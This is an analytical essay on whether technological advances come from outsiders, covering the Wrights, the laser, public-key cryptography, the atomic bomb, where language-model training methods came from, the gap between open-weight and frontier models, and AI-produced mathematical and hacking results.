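
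The Wrights worked outside any established research organization, but they were aiming at powered flight and others in the field knew of their work. Wilbur lectured to engineers in Chicago in 1901, and Langley asked to see their gliding experiments in 1902. Their lead lasted three to five years. Europeans made their first recognized powered flights in 1906, but still had nothing to match the Wrights' control when Wilbur flew in France in 1908.

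### The first laser

In December 1958 Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs and Charles Townes of Columbia University published a detailed proposal for a laser, and several laboratories set out to build one. Bell Labs was the favorite. TRG, a small defense contractor, had hired Gordon Gould, who had worked out his own design as a graduate student at Columbia. TRG asked the Pentagon's research agency for $300,000 and got $999,000. But the Pentagon classified the project, and Gould could not get the security clearance he needed to work on it.

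On May 16, 1960, Theodore Maiman produced the first laser light at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, with a budget of about $50,000 from his employer. He used a small ruby inside a coiled photographic flash lamp. Schawlow had publicly dismissed that kind of ruby because more than half of its active atoms must leave their lowest energy state before it will work. Another researcher's measurement also suggested that ruby wasted nearly all the light it absorbed. Maiman, who had used ruby in microwave amplifiers, repeated the measurement and found that most of the energy came back out as red light. He then calculated that a bright enough flash would make the ruby work.

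Maiman worked in the field and was trying to build a laser, so he was an outsider only in that his employer, Hughes, was not a favorite to build the first one. Other laboratories soon copied his device, and in December 1960 Ali Javan's group at Bell Labs made a helium-neon laser, using a different design that it had been developing since before Maiman's success. Without Maiman, the first laser would probably have come about seven months later, so his success was a famous upset but hardly a decisive advance.

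### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method for agreeing on a key over an open channel. The two sides openly choose a large prime number p and another number g. One side then picks a secret number a, and the other picks a secret number b. The first sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p, and the second sends the remainder for g^b. Each side raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder after dividing by p. Both get the remainder for g^(ab), which becomes their key. An eavesdropper who saw both messages would have to work out a or b from them, and nobody knew a fast way to do that for large numbers.

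Governments had the money and expertise in cryptography, and colleagues warned Hellman that it was foolish to compete with the National Security Agency, which broke codes for the US government. Diffie had left a job to travel the country learning about the subject. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had proposed a related idea for a class project in 1974, but his instructor rejected it.

Yet people inside a program aimed at the problem had found the answer first. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, which wanted a cheaper way to distribute keys. In 1970 he showed in an internal report that secure communication without a shared secret was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined, found a practical method in 1973, and their colleague Malcolm Williamson soon found the equivalent of the Stanford method. GCHQ made little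 use of these results and kept them secret until 1997.

The Stanford group did not know about GCHQ's work. GCHQ was more than six years ahead on the basic idea, and more than three years ahead on Cocks's method, which three researchers at MIT rediscovered in 1977. The outsiders made public-key cryptography available to the public, but GCHQ found it first. A historian writing in 1990, while GCHQ's work was still secret, would have counted it as a clear success for outsiders. Other counts of outside advances could contain the same mistake wherever governments or companies keep their results secret.

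### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 nobody had a program to build an atomic bomb. In Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons and trying to identify the products, which they expected to be elements about as heavy as uranium. Instead they found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Leo Szilard, who had applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, had been looking for an element that could sustain one and had missed uranium. The discovery of fission therefore came from outside the work aimed at a chain reaction or a bomb, although other laboratories were studying the same reaction and would probably have found it before long.

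Another important step that needed few resources came from Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 were refugees in Birmingham. Britain classed them as enemy aliens, so they could not work on secret radar research. They calculated that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The figure was too low, but it persuaded the British government to take the idea seriously.

Making the uranium-235 and plutonium was much harder. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, mostly to build and run the plants that produced them. Physicists everywhere had known about fission since early 1939, but Germany's much smaller program never built a working reactor. The Soviet Union had able physicists of its own and spies inside the Manhattan Project, but it still needed an enormous program and did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after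 the United States.

### When the final step is expensive

These cases suggest that the cost of the final step affects who can take it. People with little money could build a glider or a small laser, or work out a new use for prime numbers, but they could not build a plant to separate uranium. Suppose that each of 200 outside groups has a 1 percent chance of making an advance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 percent. If only 3 of the groups can afford the final step, the chance falls to 3 percent, even though the groups' ideas are just as good.

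A low cost gives outsiders a chance at an advance but doesn't make them likely to get there first. GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography before outside researchers did, and Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947 with materials that fit on a workbench. A high cost is a better guide to who will succeed because it rules out most groups, which is one reason nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium. But it rules them out only for the expensive step. The Manhattan Project depended on earlier work by small groups, who discovered fission and estimated the size of a bomb.

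Four chosen cases cannot prove any of this. People remember the Wrights and Maiman partly because they beat better-funded rivals, and there is no complete list of the outsiders and small teams that failed. The atomic bomb is bound to differ from a few famous upsets in some way, and cost may not be the difference that matters. The bomb was also the only one of the four that a government built in wartime. A fair test would start with a list of advances chosen without regard to who made them, and estimate the cost of each final step before looking at who took it.

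Even if the rule is right, it is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows how many resources a step requires until someone has taken it. In 1939 Niels Bohr thought that separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would require turning the whole United States into a factory, so a forecaster who believed him would have expected nobody to build one.

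## Where the methods behind today's language models came from

Few organizations can afford to train a leading language model, but inventing a method that improves the training can be cheap, because researchers can often test an idea on a small model first. If cost affects who does this work, the largest companies should carry out nearly all the big training runs, while outsiders might still invent many of the methods. Several studies have tried to establish who invented them. Most cover *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

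### Who gets the credit

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) examines the ten largest language models that their developers had publicly described by June 2023, including Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA. It traces each method behind these models to the earliest publication found and credits the method to the companies where that publication's authors worked. Of 26 methods, it credits 14 to Google (not counting its subsidiary DeepMind), 5 to OpenAI and 3 to Meta. The ten models had adopted Google's methods 55 times in all, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times.

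These figures compare companies and can't show how much came from universities. Cottier and colleagues left out any innovation whose authors had only academic affiliations, such as the Adam optimizer, a widely used procedure for adjusting a model during training. They counted teams that mixed academic and company researchers as industry. They therefore credited layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, to Google, although two of its three authors worked only at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at both. Some methods had no clear origin, such as weight decay, which the team dropped because its history may go back to 1943.

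*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations behind two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It records whether each innovation came from industry or academia. The paper doesn't give totals, but its entries add up to 29 from industry and 7 from universities. The catalog also doesn't name the companies. According to the affiliations on the original papers, 20 of the 29 industry innovations came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or OpenAI, 5 from DeepSeek, and 4 from smaller companies.

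If DeepSeek counts as a recognized leader, 11 of the 36 innovations, or 31 percent, came from organizations other than the recognized leaders. If it doesn't, the count rises to 16, or 44 percent. The higher figure is probably inflated, since Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, and five of the 17 innovations that the catalog lists for DeepSeek's model are DeepSeek's own.

Universities produced a larger share of the older and more widely shared methods. They produced three of the four innovations from before 2018. Only five of the 36 innovations appear in both models, and two of those came from universities: byte-pair encoding, which splits words into reusable pieces, and AdamW, an improved version of Adam. Another of the five, rotary position embedding, encodes the order of the words. Jianlin Su of Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company that few Western researchers knew,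 described it in blog posts in 2021, and it spread to American and Chinese models within a few years.

### What the methods cost to develop

Barnett's main purpose was to estimate how much compute each innovation had needed, by adding up the training of every model in the paper that introduced it. Sorting the catalog's entries by size gives this distribution:

| Compute used in the original experiments | Innovations | From universities |
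|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | 1 |
| Less than 10^20 FLOP | 5 | 2 |
| 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP | 4 | 3 |
| 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP | 6 | 0 |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | 5 | 0 |
| More than 10^23 FLOP | 7 | 1 |

Half of the innovations needed less than 10^21 FLOP, including six of the seven from universities. This fits the idea that cost determines which steps outsiders can take, though seven cases are very few. Those nine innovations with "negligible" compute needs were not all cheap to test, either. Most are ways of spreading a training run over many chips, so testing them takes little computing time but a lot of hardware, in one case the equivalent of about 480 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

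Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that such caps alone would probably not slow the invention of new methods dramatically. By the same reasoning, a group with a single eight-H100 server could have developed about half of the innovations in the catalog.

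That may not last, because among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount used grew about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues, the median will be about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and the median hardware around 1,000 H100s. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests showing that a method still worked in large models, so a university might be able to afford the successful experiment in a paper but not the search that led to it.

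The transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, was among the cheapest of these methods to develop. Google's researchers developed it on a single machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in their published experiments. OpenAI later used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, about 500,000 times as much. Many universities could have paid for the transformer experiments in 2017, but a leading company ran them first.

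### Two innovations that outweigh the rest

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each innovation contributed, whereas a catalog gives the transformer the same weight as a slightly better way of filtering web pages. The paper's unit is the *compute-equivalent gain*. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs only C ÷ f(C), the gain is f(C). Writing the gain as a function of C allows for methods that help more as models get larger.

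The team trained small language models with and without various changes. Most changes gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7 times over the older design, but the measured total was 7.9 times because the gains overlapped. The smaller improvements seemed to help about equally at every scale the team tried.

The gain from switching to the transformer, by contrast, grew with scale. The older design, the *LSTM*, reads text one word at a time and updates an internal memory. A transformer works out how relevant the other words are to each word, and can do this for all the words in a training passage at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues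 estimated a 352-fold gain for an early transformer.

The other innovation whose gain depended on scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. For a given budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. DeepMind then used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it performed better than Gopher. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from this rebalancing at a factor of 3.7.

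Everything else they included gave a combined gain of 2.6, and the overall gain was 3,360. Because gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms:

- transformer: log 352 ÷ log 3,360 = 72 percent
- Chinchilla rebalancing: log 3.7 ÷ log 3,360 = 16 percent
- everything else: log 2.6 ÷ log 3,360 = 12 percent

The two innovations together account for 88 percent of the gain. That figure is uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and better tuning might have helped the LSTM at larger scales. But the two still accounted for most of the gain when the team made the transformer's growing advantage 25 percent stronger or weaker. Other researchers had earlier estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained.

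Most of the measured progress thus depends on where two innovations came from:

| Sense of "outside" | Transformer | Chinchilla rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| By aim | Outside, if the advance is general-purpose language models, because the work was aimed mainly at translation | Inside: DeepMind was looking for the best use of a training budget |
| By field | Inside | Inside |
| By organization | Inside: Google | Inside: DeepMind |
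| Outside the watch | No: anyone following AI research was following Google | No: DeepMind was equally prominent |

The transformer would be credited to a university instead of a leading company if its history started in 2014 rather than 2017. Its central idea, *attention*, came from a 2014 paper on translation by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, who worked on it at the University of Montreal. They added attention to a network that still read one word at a time. In June 2017, Google's team kept the attention and removed the one-at-a-time reading.

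It is also unclear how much later the transformer would have appeared without Google. A month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that also avoided reading one word at a time, but used a different kind of network. They might have reached something like the transformer within a year or two, or they might have kept using their own design.

Researchers at leading companies also took the step from translation to language models. Cottier and colleagues credit a Google team that was trying to generate Wikipedia articles in 2018. OpenAI released its first GPT model a few months later.

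Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test. An outside group working at small scale might invent such a method and drop it because the gain seemed too small to matter.

### The Toronto result of 2012

Google and DeepMind made these advances using large neural networks trained on fast parallel chips. That approach had its most famous success at a university. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. Their network, later known as AlexNet, missed the right category 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the best entry from another team. They had trained it for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

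The Toronto group was an insider in its aim, since it had entered a contest for exactly this task. It was an outsider organizationally, and Cottier and colleagues note that the original paper had no industry affiliation. It was also partly an outsider by field, because most rival teams were computer-vision specialists who hand-designed the visual features their programs looked for, while Hinton's group studied neural networks in general and let the network learn its own features.

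Specialists, at least, were already following the work that led to Toronto's success. Microsoft, IBM and Google had been working with Hinton's group or its methods on speech recognition. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had also won smaller image contests in 2011 with neural networks trained on graphics cards. They might well have produced a similar upset within a few years, in which case Toronto's success hastened the change but was not its only possible source.

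The three were outsiders only briefly. Google bought their newly formed company in March 2013, and Sutskever helped found OpenAI in 2015. A list of leading companies would have missed the Toronto group in October 2012 but covered its members six months later, through Google.

### Data, scale and company know-how

Lists of methods include few improvements in training data. Only four of Barnett's 36 innovations concern data or how to split it into tokens. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared progress in model-building recipes with progress in training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in recipes over the period was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much compute, and the improvement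 in data was equivalent to using 12 times as much.

This is consistent with the large share that Gundlach and colleagues give to the transformer, because the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer. Patel and Han also caution that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot measure. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may really be better data.

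If so, it is hard to know who deserves the credit. Some of the public collections came from outsiders. For example, EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers on a chat server, assembled the Pile. But the leading companies keep their own collections private, so nobody outside can tell whether they made the same improvements earlier.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the effect of private know-how on the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, the release date (which captures methods that everyone shares) and the company that made the model, and attributed the rest to the individual model.

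Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79. Models from the last part of the period scored 0.69 higher on the same scale than equally large ones from the first part. The shared progress therefore had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79)). Over the same period, the compute used for the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

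Company methods mattered more among smaller models, where some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Efficiency could also differ by a factor of more than 40 between two models from the same company. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included, so the model that reached that score with the least compute apparently came from a small developer. Some of that reduction may be due to larger models, since a small model can learn from the output of a larger one whose training compute is not counted in the small model's total.

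Inventions can matter a lot at the frontier even if the 80 to 90 percent is right, because the regression can only explain differences between models. It attributes almost nothing to the transformer, which nearly all of them use, although a 5,000-fold increase in compute would have achieved much less without it. The result does suggest that a company with a clever method but little compute was unlikely to take the lead between 2022 and 2025.

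### How closely the followers follow

A company's chances of catching up depend partly on how it tries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Many Chinese companies have that much or less. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A company with less compute than its rivals could get ahead only by inventing better methods. Scarcity gives it a reason to take risks on unusual ideas, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so the richest can test more ideas, and they also pay researchers more. Epoch AI observes that scaling laws, transformer-based language models and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, even if the initial work did not require much compute.

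Copying an advance is easier than making one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's program scored about 80 percent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Leading labs can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their methods.

Companies that are behind can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which developers loosely call *distillation*. Epoch AI guesses that this cuts the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, but not tenfold. Overall, a company with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though a large breakthrough in methods might change that. The evidence for this is patchy, and much of it comes from a few benchmarks.

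The distance between *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, and the best closed models is usually measured by how long the open ones take to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched what Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

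Other estimates are longer. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months, or six under a stricter test for catching up. In computer security, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. The results also depend on whether developers could have prepared for the test. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

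These figures compare released models. If a company withholds its strongest model for three months, a competitor three months behind its products is six months behind its research. A short lag also doesn't show that followers are inventing much, because a company that only copied others could stay three months behind indefinitely.

### DeepSeek's R1

The best-known recent surprise from a follower came on January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The company had grown out of a Chinese hedge fund and was less than two years old. R1 is a *reasoning model*, trained by trial and error with rewards to work through a problem at length before answering. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, as investors wondered whether good models still required so many chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1 and guesses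 that OpenAI used ten times as much for its reasoning model, o1.

Specialists had less reason to be surprised by R1. DeepSeek had published two of the methods in Barnett's catalog in January and May 2024. That November it released a preview of R1, and the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with its founder. In December it released DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, with a detailed technical report. Although DeepSeek was not one of the leading organizations, people who followed Chinese AI were already watching it. Someone who tracked only the largest training runs could have missed R1, since its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

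R1 was not a decisive advance in capability either. Raschka puts it 130 days behind at release, counting from OpenAI's preview of o1. Several other companies produced reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's larger contribution may have been to publish a working recipe and give away the model.

The closest parallels in 2026 are Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that these models matter more commercially than R1, which they say nobody used for economically valuable work. The new models can do many of the programming tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its recent growth. But neither is an example of an unknown group taking the lead. Forecasters already knew both companies, and Epoch AI had been scoring their earlier models since 2025. Kimi K3 was also 95 days behind the closed frontier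 when it came out.

### Methods that companies keep secret

Every count of innovations depends on what developers publish, and the leading companies now publish less about their best models. In 2023, Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 because too little was known about how OpenAI and Google had built them. Barnett could study only open models. Both studies probably undercount the leading companies' recent inventions and so overstate the share that came from outside those companies.

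Counting only published methods could greatly overstate the share that came from outside the leading companies. If those companies invented 60 methods and published 20 of them, while everyone else invented 20 and published them all, outsiders would appear to have invented half of the methods when they had invented a quarter.

Secrecy can also lead people to credit the wrong inventor. OpenAI released the first of the new reasoning models but revealed little about its training, and DeepSeek then published its own method. A catalog based on the earliest detailed publication would credit DeepSeek, much as historians credited Stanford with public-key cryptography while GCHQ's work was secret. Some errors go the other way, because a company that uses a method from a university paper in a leading model has no obligation to say so. If it doesn't, the university gets no credit for the innovation.

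The regression by Mertens and colleagues roughly tests how much secret methods matter, because a company with much better ones should have models that score higher than their compute predicts. The best-scoring model came from Meta at the start of the period they studied and from OpenAI at the end. Between the two, scores rose by 2.5 points in log-odds, and they attribute only 0.3 of that to the difference between the companies, equivalent to about 2.4 times as much compute. But the standard error for OpenAI's effect is nearly as large as the effect, partly because outsiders have to guess how much compute closed models used. The regression would also miss a secret that all the leading companies had discovered separately, since it would count that as shared progress.

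Reasoning is the largest known omission. Barnett excluded everything after pretraining, Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023, and Mertens and colleagues removed reasoning models because they couldn't measure the compute these models use while answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, more than they found for the Chinchilla rebalancing. Including reasoning would add a major advance that came from inside, by both aim and organization, since OpenAI was trying to make its models reason better.

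## Abilities that AI systems gained without a program aimed at them

A developer can train a model to reason better without deciding beforehand everything it will be able to do. Specialists in other fields had pursued some of the resulting abilities for decades. Whether such an advance counts as coming from outside depends on the observer's field. In 2018, a structural biologist would have called DeepMind an outsider, even though people who followed AI considered it a leader.

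### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Working out that shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists wanted to calculate it from the order of the amino acids. In 1994 they started CASP, a contest held every two years. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and the contestants try to predict those shapes. A score of 100 on the main scale means that every part of the predicted chain is close to its true position.

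DeepMind, then best known for programs that played Go, first entered the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2018 and won. Two years later, its AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organizers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 specifically to predict protein structures, and it could do nothing else. The work came only partly from outside the field, since John Jumper, who led the project, had written a doctoral thesis on simulating proteins. DeepMind also used about 170,000 known structures that biologists had made public, and relied on their finding that amino acids which mutate together across species tend to touch in the folded protein. The company was an outsider to the field in 2018, but by 2020 everyone at CASP was watching it.

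### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six hard problems worth seven points each. DeepMind's program for the contest relied on *formal proof*, in which a system writes every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. In 2024 its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems needed up to three days for some problems, while students get nine hours for all six.

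In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. Both were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the students' time limit.

OpenAI described its model as a general reasoning model with no special method for the Olympiad. Google had given Gemini extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some hints about approaching Olympiad problems. The result therefore came only partly from work with other aims, and it came from within the organizations pursuing it. It was probably not decisive either, because a specialized formal-proof system from the startup Harmonic also solved five of the six problems that summer.

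### A cryptography task that produced a faster algorithm

A much clearer case of an advance made without a program aimed at it came in October 2026 and concerned two standard problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook algorithms take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. After decades of very slight improvements, many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

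*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumptions that 3SUM takes essentially quadratic time and APSP essentially cubic time, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The central algorithm came from Anthropic's model Claude. An employee had set an internal research version to work on open problems in cryptography, including one about codes that are secure only if a certain network problem is hard. Claude was supposed to verify and improve these codes, but it found a faster way to solve the network problem, which undermined the assumption behind them. The session produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input.

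Theorists had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into a matrix multiplication problem, where matrices are tables of numbers. One table has N rows and only D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, but only N²/√D of them are needed. Computing the needed entries one at a time takes D steps each, or N²√D steps in all. Computing the whole product takes at least N² steps. The published algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps when D is small enough. It adapts a multiplication method from 1982 by leaving out operations that affect only the unneeded entries.

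The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 10^(9 × 0.0008), or less than 2 percent, even if the new algorithm has no extra overhead. The result matters because it shows that a widely held assumption was false.

Two specialists, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, had tried similar approaches with other multiplication identities, without success. Nobody knows how long they would have needed to try the right one, but the problems had gone so long without improvement that Claude's result has a stronger claim than most to being decisive. A complexity theorist would say the result came from an outside organization as well as from a program with other aims, though Anthropic was one of the most obvious companies to watch for anyone following AI.

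In November, specialists got a comparable result by using a commercial model themselves. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Since 1995, computer scientists had known how to find one in time proportional to the size of the network by using random choices. The new algorithm does so without randomness. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

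This advance came from research aimed at it and from within the field. It is harder to classify by organization, because the ideas came from a leading company's model but three academics wrote the paper. Someone who followed only OpenAI's announcements could have missed it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all of these zeros lie on one line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving it. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

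The AI system did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6 percent. It combined recent work by several mathematicians with a paper from 2000. Anthropic called the result an "unintended byproduct". This comes close to the Walpolian type in Yaqub's classification, in which a search for one thing leads to the solution of a different problem. The two problems are so closely related, however, that the result came from outside the research aimed at it only in a narrow sense.

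Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis that month as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof either. Both may have been right about the techniques, but a proof came three months later.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that it proved exactly the right statement and checking it with several independent programs.

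Alpöge is a mathematician who was trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, so the proof came from within the field and from work aimed at it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge recalls guiding the work toward a situation like a simpler one where two ideas had already combined well. After that, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses the months of expert guidance and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. The 3SUM algorithm needed no such guidance, so how much a model needs an expert seems to vary greatly by problem.

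Alpöge's proof may also have had a rival. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. If it can be repaired, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will look more like a discovery that people reached independently, and AI's contribution will have been to make it happen sooner.

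### Other results from the same two companies

Several other mathematical advances in late 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI at nearly the same time. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress he made with Alpöge only hours earlier, building on a program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On November 23, both companies released proofs of VP≠VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. It states that the permanent, one way of combining the numbers in a matrix, is much harder to compute than the determinant, a similar one. The proofs give slightly different bounds on how hard the permanent is to compute, which suggests that neither company had simply copied the other.

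OpenAI had also released hundreds of results on October 6. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the number at 372, and Williams puts it at 706. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would settle how well computers can approximate the answers to many hard problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her.

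In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to convert Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. He expected it to take several years. Anthropic reports that Claude finished the conversion first, in 11 days, working largely on its own. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the attempt, had only meant to see whether Claude could make progress.

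Most of these advances came from work aimed at them, because somebody had chosen the problem. From mathematicians' point of view, they came from outside organizations, since until recently mathematicians had no reason to expect such proofs from software companies. But the companies had been training their models on mathematics for years, partly because a computer can check many of the answers and use them as a training signal. They developed mathematical ability deliberately, even if nobody had planned for a particular theorem.

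### Hacking

The ability to break into computers matters more for safety than any of these theorems. Governments and security companies have long tried to automate the search for *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws in software, and *exploits*, which are working attacks that use those flaws. The Pentagon's research agency held a contest in 2016 in which machines attacked and defended software without human help, and another from 2023 to 2025 in which teams used AI to find and repair flaws.

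In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a general-purpose language model. Anthropic gave the model only to selected technology and security companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model to hack and that the skill was "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

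This is plausible because repairing a flaw requires understanding how the software fails, which is much of what an attacker needs to know. But outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and "explicitly" could still allow a model to practice finding bugs in thousands of programs, as long as no one called it training in hacking. The safest description is that Anthropic was aiming to improve the model's programming, and its hacking ability improved as well.

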